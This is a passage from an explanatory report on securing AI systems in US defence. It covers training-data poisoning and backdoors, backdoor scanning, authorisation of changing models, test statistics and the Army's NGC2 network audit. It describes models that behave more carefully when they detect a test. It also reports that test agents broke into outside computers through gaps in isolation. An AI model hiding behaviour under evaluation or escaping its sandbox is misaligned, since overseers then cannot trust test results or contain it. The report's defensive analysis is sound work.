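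The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives realistic safety training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, a backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that a large dataset does not protect a model just by diluting the poisoned data, but it does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished commercial product.

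### What the NSA-led guidance recommends

Poisoning a training set can be cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with the FBI, CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the page or image that developers will later download. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack costs about $1,000 for some datasets, and as little as $60 in one case. An attacker can also add false text to Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy is made, leaving editors little time to correct it before it enters the copy that developers download. By one estimate, such edits could reach 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

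The agencies recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and every later change to it. People can add entries to this record but can't alter old ones without detection. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. Those who compile the dataset should store a hash of each item, and developers should discard any download that doesn't match its hash. Developers should also check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. These measures detect later changes, but they don't detect poisoning that happened before an item was first hashed. Pages gathered directly from the web have no trusted original to compare against, so NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet such pages not to use them.

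A buyer of a finished model can't apply most of these controls, so the guidance suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Because this covers only known material, a supplier could honestly certify a dataset with 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found. The agencies acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is a best-effort task and want suppliers to provide evidence, if possible, that their filters work.

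They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few. The October study, published five months later, casts doubt on this advice because the backdoors worked about equally well when the models were trained on far more clean text. The language-switching experiment suggests that training on clean data after the poisoning may help more, but a buyer would have to test whether it had worked.

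Drift happens when the data a system receives in use becomes different from its training data, for instance because a supplier starts reporting distances in kilometres instead of miles. NSA recommends monitoring inputs and results, and regularly updating models with current data. Its rule of thumb is that a slow decline in accuracy suggests drift, while a sudden, dramatic change suggests an attack. This can help catch crude tampering, but a backdoor may cause no decline until someone uses the trigger, and a patient attacker could change the data gradually.

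### Searching for planted behaviour

Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Searching the training data for suspicious phrases may also fail. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt absent from its training data.

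In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a more direct approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the researchers' scanner first prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for possible triggers in them. It then adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's outputs and internal activity change in the ways the researchers had observed in backdoored models. The scan requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

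The researchers recovered working triggers from several kinds of models, but they mostly studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model subtly favour one supplier, or misjudge a threat only when several ordinary facts occur together, would be harder to find. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't run it.

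A clean scan therefore makes some backdoors less likely but doesn't show that the model is safe. The headquarters should also test the assistant on the kinds of tasks it will do there, including reading documents with planted instructions, and repeat the tests after updates. If the tests miss a backdoor, the signed limit in Captain Hall's token would still block a very large fuel order.

### Open weights or a hosted model

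The supplier of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. With a hosted closed model, the supplier keeps the weights and customers send prompts to its servers. The choice affects which checks the headquarters can make itself.

| | Open-weight model on the buyer's servers | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming which model is running | The buyer checks the hashes | The buyer relies on the supplier |
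| Keeping the same version | As long as the buyer keeps the files | As long as the supplier offers it |
| Searching the weights for backdoors | The buyer or any outside laboratory can do it | Only the supplier and those it allows |
| Knowing the training data | Only if the supplier discloses it | Only if the supplier discloses it |
| Fixing a fault | The buyer has to find and install a fix | The supplier can fix it for everyone at once |

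A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data or methods. The licence field in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list can distinguish between these cases. Anyone can also change an open-weight model and upload the altered copy under a similar name, so the buyer should get the signature from the original developer.

A hosted model may have better protection against theft and a larger team looking for faults. But the CISA guidance warns that hosted software can change so often that a new SBOM for every version could overwhelm both supplier and buyer. The buyer can ask for fixed versions, advance notice of changes and independent tests with access to the weights. If the supplier installs a closed model on the buyer's secret network, the contract can also require a signed list of file hashes.

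If the planning assistant uses an open-weight model, staff can more easily confirm that the model they are using is the one they tested. That is a good reason to prefer one if it performs the task well enough, although the headquarters then needs people who can test and maintain it. A model that is kept unchanged also keeps its faults. As depots, routes and equipment change, an assistant that passed its tests a year ago may start to make mistakes even though every hash still matches.

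## How can a system be authorised when its model keeps changing?

The headquarters will eventually have to replace the assistant's model, either to correct its mistakes or because the supplier withdraws the old one. But an official accepted the risk of running the assistant after seeing tests of the old model. Under Pentagon guidance, a new model in an approved system needs a new assessment but usually not a new authorisation. This suits ordinary software, because tests can show most of what a new version will do. Tests of an AI model only estimate how often it will fail, and the estimate may no longer hold once someone changes the model, its instructions or the documents it reads.

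### How a system gets its authority to operate

The Pentagon has long granted authority to operate through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST wrote for US government agencies. It has seven steps. For the planning assistant, they would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare: the headquarters decides who is responsible for the assistant and lists the information it will handle.
2. Categorise: the team rates the harm that a leak, a falsified record or an outage could do. A leaked intelligence report might rate high, and an outage only moderate if officers can still order fuel by telephone.
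3. Select: the team takes the security controls that match those ratings from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and records any it adds or leaves out.
4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place.
5. Assess: an assessor checks that the controls work.
6. Authorise: the authorising official reads the evidence, including a list of unfixed weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. The official can grant the authority to operate, attach conditions or refuse.
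7. Monitor: staff watch for new weaknesses and review the controls at least once a year.

The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, published in July 2025, adapts this process to AI. It separates the model from the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, software and security monitoring around the model (DoD, 2025). The infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate. The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only instead of needing its own authority, and the team adds the results to the evidence for the whole system.

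According to DoD, authorising officials are not responsible for how well the model performs, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This makes sense for a security official who knows little about fuel planning. But an assistant could pass its security review and still send fuel to the wrong depot. The headquarters therefore has to make somebody else responsible for the quality of the orders.

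The RMF evidence describes the system as it was when the assessor checked it, and a team that releases software every week can't prepare new evidence each time. Since 2022, DoD has offered a continuous authority to operate, or cATO. The official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without asking again. To qualify, the team must monitor its controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen and use an approved DevSecOps design. DoD has also published criteria for "software factories", the shared tools and teams that produce these releases. In July 2025, however, it was still working out what an AI system would have to do to qualify.

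In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, criticising the RMF for "static checklists" and slow manual work. The new scheme has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Engineers stress-test a system before it becomes fully operational, switch on automated monitoring when they deploy it, and then track its condition on live dashboards. A dashboard can show a missing patch or a burst of failed logins, but it will show that the assistant has started to confuse two depots only if someone has built a measure for that. The announcement gives no rule for changes to AI models.

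Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented the construct as the RMF's successor, but the older documents remain in use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that still relies on the tailoring guide DoD wrote for the RMF.

### One release through the pipeline

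Suppose the supply system rejects valid orders when an officer types a depot code in lower case. A developer fixes the program and a colleague reviews the change. A chain of automated steps, called a pipeline, then builds the program, runs several thousand small tests, searches the source code for common security errors and checks the program's components against lists of known flaws.

If the program passes, the pipeline packs it into a container, a package that holds everything the program needs to run, and signs it. The team tests the container on a copy of the supply system with invented data. A release manager then approves it. One server switches to the new version, and the others follow if no errors appear. If something goes wrong, staff restart the old container.

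The developer may have used AI to write the correction. According to MeriTalk, the September instruction treats such code as unverified input and requires the same kind of review and testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. The team must also record which models and versions it used to generate or test the software.

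MLOps applies the DevSecOps approach to models, including their data, training, evaluation, release and monitoring. Its stages correspond closely to those of DevSecOps, but the work in them differs.

| Stage | Correction to the supply system | New model for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Read the changed code | Check the origin, labels and quality of the training data, if the team has it |
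| Build | Turn the code into a program | Train a model, adapt one or choose one from a supplier |
| Test | Compare outputs with known correct answers | Run sample jobs and attacks, and estimate how often the model fails |
| Release in stages | Switch one server, then the rest | Have the model draft orders that nobody sends, then give it a small share of real jobs |
| Monitor | Look for crashes and slow replies | Look for drift as well, for example more corrections by officers |
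| Roll back | Restart the old container | Restore the old model with its instructions, tools and document index |

A staged release takes longer for a model because people have to judge its work. If the headquarters drafts 400 orders a day and gives the new model 5 per cent of them, the model will draft 20 a day, and officers will need 15 days to review 300.

Monitoring for drift needs a baseline. If officers normally correct 4 per cent of drafts, they should correct about eight in a week with 200 drafts. If nothing had changed, the chance of sixteen or more corrections would be less than 1 per cent, so the team should investigate if that happens. The cause could be the model, a change in the incoming reports or a new officer who checks more carefully. A low count can also mislead, because officers who have stopped reading the drafts will correct none.

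Before a model enters service, DoD wants teams to decide what would lead them to retrain it. It leaves the thresholds for acceptable performance to the Pentagon's AI office and the owners of each system. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system if the reasons are recorded.

To roll back, the team has to restore all the parts together. For instance, if it changed the embedding model that converts documents into vectors, the old assistant can't search the new index. The team can't roll back if the supplier of a hosted model has already withdrawn the old version, and rolling back doesn't recall orders that officers have already sent.

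### What a clean test shows

The supply system rejects any order above the limit in the officer's token. The code does this with a single comparison between two numbers, and anyone who reads it can see that nothing else affects the result. If the limit is 25,000 litres, a tester can therefore cover every possible quantity with three orders, one just below the limit, one at it and one just above it. These tests will give the same results if repeated later.

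Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, so each test only samples its behaviour. Retraining the model to correct one mistake can also change its answers to unrelated questions, because the same weights produce all of them. The team therefore can't test only the behaviour it meant to change.

When a sample contains no failures, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If p is the true failure rate and n is the number of independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

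(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6 per cent. To show that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 jobs, the team needs about 30,000 clean tests. If an officer takes five minutes to check each draft, the checking takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person, and the team must start again with each new model.

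Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unreliable model will be accepted by chance. A model that fails in 1 per cent of jobs will pass 300 tests without a failure about one time in 20. If the supplier sends 20 updates this unreliable, and the headquarters accepts any update with a clean result, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will accept at least one.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A team might write 30 scenarios and word each one ten ways to get 300 tests. But a model that passes with one wording will often pass with the other nine, so in the worst case the team learns only as much as it would from 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

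Conditions may change after the tests. For example, the assistant might never fail on routine orders but get one in five wrong when a port closes. If port closures make up 1 per cent of the test jobs, the overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent, and 300 tests have a better than even chance of finding no failures. When the port does close, most of the day's orders may depend on it, and a fifth of those will be wrong. The same caution applies when one organisation reuses another's test results. DoD encourages reuse to save time, but expects the new user to check that the evidence fits the new purpose.

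Attackers look for rare failures and repeat whatever works. A failure rate of one in a million offers little protection if an attacker can find the input that causes it. In CAISI's hijacking tests, a new attack usually succeeded against a model that had resisted the strongest known attack most of the time.

Some models can also detect a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included comments that it was probably being tested. Invented names, round numbers and empty inboxes can reveal that a supply system is simulated. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects such signs, its clean test results may not carry over to real work. Testers can make a simulation harder to detect by replaying past jobs with real paperwork, and they can compare the test results with what officers find in the staged release.

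An official should therefore not rely on model tests alone to rule out a disastrous action. The limit on fuel orders is ordinary code, so the team can test it almost completely, and it applies whichever model drafted the order. The team can then use model tests to check whether the assistant is accurate enough to be worth using within that limit.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

When the model's weights change, earlier clean test results no longer count. Even a one-sentence edit to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can change its behaviour as much as new weights can. A new tool changes the harm the assistant can do, for example by letting it send orders that it could previously only draft. Adding another stock report to the library changes little, but adding public news for the first time exposes the assistant to text from strangers. The supplier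 of a hosted model can also replace the model or adjust its filters without anyone at the headquarters touching the system.

The headquarters can't ask for a new decision whenever someone files a report. It would be reasonable to log routine additions to the library, and to rerun the tests after a change of model or prompt and send the official the results. It would also be reasonable to require a new decision before the assistant gets a tool that lets it take actions or a source that outsiders can write to. A change of model should also require a new decision if the new results are worse or the team can't repeat the old tests.

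Ordinary software can enforce part of this. The hash check on the model's files can also cover the approved prompt and tool list, so the assistant won't start if any of them differs. With a hosted model, staff can ask the same questions every day and compare the answers. This should catch a large change, but probably not a subtle one.

Official US texts cover these changes unevenly. DoD gives the clearest rule in its tailoring guide. Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but the team must assess the model and scan it for vulnerabilities. If the risk has changed, the system should get a new authorisation, and the authorising official makes the final decision. DoD does not say how large the change in risk has to be, so two officials could treat the same update differently. However, an official who knows the mission may also make a better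 decision than a fixed rule would produce.

NIST is preparing control overlays, which are sets of controls selected from its SP 800-53 catalogue and adapted to particular kinds of system. They are meant to cover language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, they will deal with components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. Organisations will be able to choose how much of them to use.

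NIST had hoped to publish the first draft for public comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. When it renamed the project on 20 October 2026, the project page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion outline from January 2026. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), concerns predictive AI, so the overlays that would fit the planning assistant are probably further from publication.

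The US Congress addressed AI security in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a Pentagon-wide policy on the cyber security of AI, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering and attacks through suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, and procurement rules that make contractors follow it. The framework covers source code, weights, development data and the software used to evaluate models. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawback of slowing AI down.

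| Change | Tailoring guide | Control overlays, still unfinished | Sections 1512 and 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New assessment, and a new authorisation if the risk has changed | Named as a component to protect | Named in 1513, and 1512 covers tampering |
| System prompt | General controls on configuration changes | Configuration settings named | Not named, but 1512 covers prompt injection |
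| Tools | Security agreements for connections to outside systems | Separate overlays planned for agents | Not named |
| Retrieval data | Review of the system's category if its information changes | Training and test data named | 1513 names data used in development |
| Supplier's updates | Supply-chain review when functions change | Overlay planned for developers | Supply-chain security and continuous monitoring |

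Neither section of the act specifies which changes require a new authorisation. The department could specify them in its policy, which was due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. An update on section 1513 was due the same day, and a report to Congress on the department's AI security was due by 31 August. There is no clear public sign that the department met these deadlines. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still due. The department may since have sent the report to the armed services committees without publishing it.

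Section 1513 also builds on a scheme that the Pentagon is revising. The new framework should, as far as feasible, extend existing ones such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect government data. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase, which would have required more contractors to be certified from 10 November. Officials argued that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still have to assess themselves and safeguard the data. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

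Contracts could give the headquarters more warning of a supplier's updates. Guidance from October lets Pentagon buyers ask suppliers about training, evaluations, safeguards and other controls that affect a model's answers, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is meant to enforce the administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but a buyer could also use the information to decide which tests to repeat.

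Congress is considering further measures. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for fiscal 2027 include both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

### An AI tool for security assessments

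If models change every few months, assessors will have to work faster, and the US Army is trying AI for part of the job. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes a tool that assesses a system's progress towards zero trust. An Army team first spent five months matching the Pentagon's 91 zero-trust activities to the thousands of detailed items that assessors test under the RMF. The tool reads a system's existing RMF results and uses the team's mapping to produce a zero-trust profile. One agent checks whether the system complies. If it doesn't, another agent identifies the gaps and points staff to the relevant policies and documents.

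In a pilot on the Army's food management system, the tool finished in about five minutes, while a human expert needed a week. The assessment found the tool 89 per cent accurate. Hochenberg doesn't say what the percentage measures or whether the tool was more often too strict or too lenient. If it is the share of the 91 activities that the tool got right, about ten results were wrong.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose the system actually meets 71 of the activities and misses 20, and the tool is wrong about 11 per cent of each group. It would wrongly flag about eight activities, and staff would spend some time on these before noticing the mistake. It would also pass about two activities that the system had missed. The second agent looks only at failures, so it would not investigate those two. To find them, an expert would have to recheck about 65 passes, which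 could take up much of the week that the tool had saved.

The tool could still help a system owner who doesn't know where to begin, which is the problem the Army team set out to solve. A list of likely gaps is useful even if it has some mistakes. An authorising official needs stronger evidence, such as a human check of every activity whose failure would do serious harm. The Army should also measure how often its human experts are wrong and repeat the trial on more systems, because a trial on one food management system is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a weapons network.

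### Unpatched systems underneath the model

The Army tool depends on earlier security tests, and continuous authorisation depends on up-to-date scans. The Pentagon has had trouble for years with both scanning for weaknesses and fixing them. On 29 June 2026, its inspector general published a summary of 12 reports issued since March 2019 on how the department finds weaknesses in its networks and installs software updates (DoW OIG, 2026). The department runs more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments, with more than 3.2 million connected devices.

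The Air Force did not always fix critical vulnerabilities. Some contractors failed to find and fix weaknesses in time, although their contracts required it. DISA, the department's network agency, offered staff mobile apps with publicly known flaws, including one that NIST had published in August 2020 and that let attackers run malicious code.

The summary draws on audits that dealt with this problem, so it can't show how common the failures are across the department. One of the 12 reports found good practice, such as scanning products before buying or using them. Some of the findings are old, and the department has completed 35 of the 41 recommendations. But the Air Force finding dates from May 2026, so the problem is not only in the past.

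For the planning assistant, a flaw in the server software could matter more than a flaw in the model. An attacker who controls the server can rewrite the system prompt, read the document library or replace the model's answers, and none of this will show up in tests of the original model.

AI is also shortening the time available to fix vulnerabilities. DoW OIG cites a recent model that found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and produced exploits for every major operating system and web browser. DoW OIG warns that attackers can now target a newly published vulnerability within hours instead of weeks.

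Fast repairs conflict with careful model testing. After engineers fix the infrastructure, DoD wants the team to test the model again in case the repair has affected it. Checking 300 drafts at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which may be longer than an attacker needs. The headquarters should therefore keep a short set of automated tests for urgent patches and complete the full set afterwards. The authorising official should agree to this in advance, so that nobody has to choose during an attack between leaving a server unpatched and making an unauthorised change.

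## What did the US Army find when it checked its new command network?

The planning assistant is invented, but the US Army is building a real battlefield network that runs AI, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In September 2025 the official responsible for authorising the prototype wrote a blunt memo about its security, which later reached the press. The memo described failures in access control, logging and the vetting of software, all of which could have occurred in a network with no AI. The Army says it has dealt with them, but most of the evidence for that comes from the Army itself.

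### Four layers and the AI inside them

NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared pool of data. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides the network into four layers. The last column shows what the Army requested for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September.

| Layer | What it does | Request |
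|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives soldiers their tools, such as a shared map of the battlefield | $215 million |
| Data | Gives all the applications a common source of information | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Provides computers, storage and cloud services | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Moves information between users by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |

Infrastructure and transport account for almost 90 per cent of the $3.3 billion, and the data layer, which AI models connect to, for about 4 per cent.

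The AI's main job is to sort through large volumes of incoming data quickly. DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026), an Army press release, describes how this worked for artillery in a 25th Infantry Division exercise in Hawaii. An AI system streamlined targeting data from different sensors. A program called the Artillery Execution Suite took the target's details from the data layer and helped soldiers calculate how to aim. The instructions then went to the guns. Commanders still chose which weapon to use.

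The division has also tried speech recognition that puts radio reports straight onto the shared map, according to the Turkish news site Ekonomim (*ABD Kara Kuvvetleri yapay zekayla hızlı karar alma sistemini test etti*). Striveworks (2026), one of the suppliers, says its software helped soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado combine intelligence from hundreds of AI systems into one view.

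### The memo of 5 September 2025

The Army announced its agreement for the first prototype on 18 July 2025 in *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The lead company was Anduril, which makes drones and military software, and its partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Seven weeks later Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo. Chiulli was also the authorising official for the prototype, so the criticism came from inside the Army but outside the team building the network.

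The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published the memo's findings on 1 October. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. Reuters also saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries the Reuters account of three main failures.

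First, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need to know. Attribute-based access control is designed to prevent this. The platform also kept no log of what users did, so if someone had copied a secret file, investigators would have had no record of who took it.

The third failure was that the platform hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessments. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others had more than 200 vulnerabilities each, which the Army still had to assess. These larger counts are a poor measure of the danger, because automated scans often flag code that an attacker can't reach. The 25 are more worrying because someone had already judged them serious.

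The three failures made each other worse. An attacker could have broken in through a faulty application, used one soldier's account to read everything on the platform, and left no trace in a user log. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk".

Published accounts of the memo describe no fault in an AI function. But the platform gave every authorised user access to everything, so an AI tool that fetched documents for a user would have had no working limits on what it could retrieve.

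### What the Army and the companies replied

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the concerns had already been addressed during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped to sort and reduce the risks. A later version of the Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), quotes him as saying he thought only one application still had some vulnerabilities. He added that the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks.

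The snapshot argument has some merit. The prototype was only weeks old, and an authorising official is supposed to find faults before a system spreads. A team can also correct many coding errors in a month. But soldiers were already using the prototype with live ammunition. According to Anduril's website, they fired 26 howitzer missions with the Artillery Execution Suite during an exercise in Colorado, faster than crews using the old system.

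The replies were also narrower than the memo. Palantir's answer covered flaws in its own product, while Chiulli's complaint about access concerned the whole platform. Garciga gave some detail about the applications, but neither he nor the companies explained publicly how they had restricted access or started logging. He said the Army might grant the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on continuous authority to operate, which lets a team release updates without seeking approval each time. This could happen the following week, barely a month after the memo.

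### A common data layer and continuous scanning

For most of the following year the Army developed two prototypes in parallel, one led by Anduril with the 4th Infantry Division and the other by Lockheed Martin with the 25th. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for both, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril leads work on the layer, and its Lattice software handles data in the field. Palantir says its Foundry software is the layer in the cloud. A third company, Raft, provides the registries of available data and services. Anduril hoped to finish connecting the 25th Division by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

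A common data layer could help with the access problem, because the Army could enforce one set of rules there instead of relying on each application to get them right. But a mistake in those rules could expose data in every unit that uses the layer. The Army's announcement presents the change as a way to expand faster and does not mention access rules.

Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* also quotes officials saying that security teams keep scanning the software while it is in use, and that the Army has turned away vendors that couldn't meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command has carried out its own defence assessments during NGC2 testing and passed the results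 to the developers.

If the Army applies these checks consistently, they will resolve the memo's complaint about unvetted applications. The officials also claim that cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a September 2025 prototype that let every user see everything.

The amount of software to check is growing, and every update to it will need scanning too. By August, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. In October the Army awarded nine companies contracts to build more, worth $93.6 million for one year, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

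### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The largest trial took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, where the 4th Infantry Division fought a simulated battle against a dedicated opposing force. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the ten-day event involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. The Army invited a small group of reporters, so there are press accounts as well as official ones, but officers supplied much of the detail in the press accounts.

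One of those officers, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This suggests progress since the memo, because the tools must track what applications do to detect unusual behaviour. Chiulli's complaint, though, was that the Army didn't log what each user did, and the incident doesn't show that this has changed. Axios doesn't report what the investigators concluded. If it was a false alarm, the tools cut soldiers off from a working application during an exercise, which in combat could do as much harm as a minor intrusion.

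Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. These reports deserve more weight than the general praise because the Army had no reason to exaggerate the problems.

Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Division, said an earlier version of the log-in made soldiers type long, complex passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it. Soldiers now log in once, and further security controls run in the background.

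Soldiers who can't get into a system under fire will find a way round it, for example by sharing one unlocked tablet, and then even a complete log would record the wrong person. The old log-in carried that risk, although it would have looked stricter on an assessor's checklist. With the new version, an enemy who picks up a dropped tablet may find it still logged in. How well it works depends on whether the background controls detect this, and the Army hasn't described them publicly.

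On 29 July, as the exercise ended, the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand across the force. Ellis was more guarded in the same announcement, calling the system "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). By September the Army was installing a basic version at III Armored Corps in Texas, the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under the new fielding process (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

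### What the auditors found

GAO's report, published on 20 August, is the most independent public account of the programme. But its auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials rather than testing the network, and they did not set out to judge its security. GAO relies on the Army's own Test and Evaluation Command for technical results.

That command evaluated an exercise the 4th Division held in January and February 2026. It reported advances in AI applications, successful data sharing with allies and enough computing power for the software. It also found the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". That qualification matters because the network is meant to survive a war against a major power, whose forces would jam its signals and attack its satellites.

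The command planned to examine next how the data layer and the cloud work together when communications are cut off, weak or intermittent, and also to review the system's vulnerabilities and how well it would survive new threats. The Army says its May exercise included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real ones, but it has not published how the network performed. GAO lists the July exercise but gives no results. The Army declared the system ready before outsiders could see whether it had passed the hardest tests.

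GAO itself found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get the network in which year. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. Officials said they planned to equip the 4th, 7th and 25th Divisions and I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027. That would leave 11 of the 15 units to equip over the next five years, or slightly more than two a year.

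The Army also had no estimate of what NGC2 would cost over its lifetime. Officials said equipping the 4th Division cost more than $1 billion. At that rate, equipping 11 similar divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the corps, replacement equipment or years of support. That support includes security patches, repeated testing and staff to watch for intrusions. Without a lifetime estimate, nobody can tell whether the Army will have enough money for that support once most of its units depend on the network.

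The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations. It replied that the Army had since drawn up a schedule to 2032 and that its cost office was checking an estimate (Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army’s Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*). The schedule meets only part of GAO's request, because it gives the number of units per year and the Army names specific units only two years ahead. In October, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, the commander of I Corps, said the pace in his corps would depend on resources he didn't control (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

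### Speed was measured, accuracy mostly wasn't reported

Better access rules, logs and vetting would make it safer to run AI on NGC2, but they wouldn't show whether the AI is accurate. There is very little public information about its accuracy. GAO's summary of the Test and Evaluation Command's findings gives no error rates for the AI applications. In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, an Army release about the July exercise published by EIN Presswire, Rangel says the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves across the network and how that helps commanders.

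Striveworks also claims that its software made coordinating intelligence more than 40 times faster and processing targets 21 times faster. It does not say how often the faster results were wrong, and no public independent test has confirmed the figures. The company says operators can monitor its models for drift, but it gives no results for that either.

A sergeant major in the 25th Division said the new artillery process was "taking out the element of human error" because data now passes from machine to machine. This removes typing mistakes, but the machines also pass along sensor and model errors that a soldier copying out the numbers might have noticed.

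A commander could use an accuracy figure for speech recognition to estimate how often map references would be wrong. If the tool heard 99.5 per cent of spoken digits correctly, an eight-digit map reference would contain at least one error about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04). Depending on which digit was wrong, the mark on the shared map could be off by ten metres or by tens of kilometres. The Army may well have measured the tool's accuracy, but it hasn't published the result.

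## Do isolation and monitoring hold when an agent oversteps its task?

An agent can overstep its task as well as make mistakes within it. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Isolation is meant to contain an agent, and monitoring to detect it if it gets out. In the best-documented case, the agents found a gap in the isolation, and staff didn't act on the warnings they had. Both controls are still worth having, but they need to work faster and be designed for agents that may look for a way round them.

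### What each control assumes

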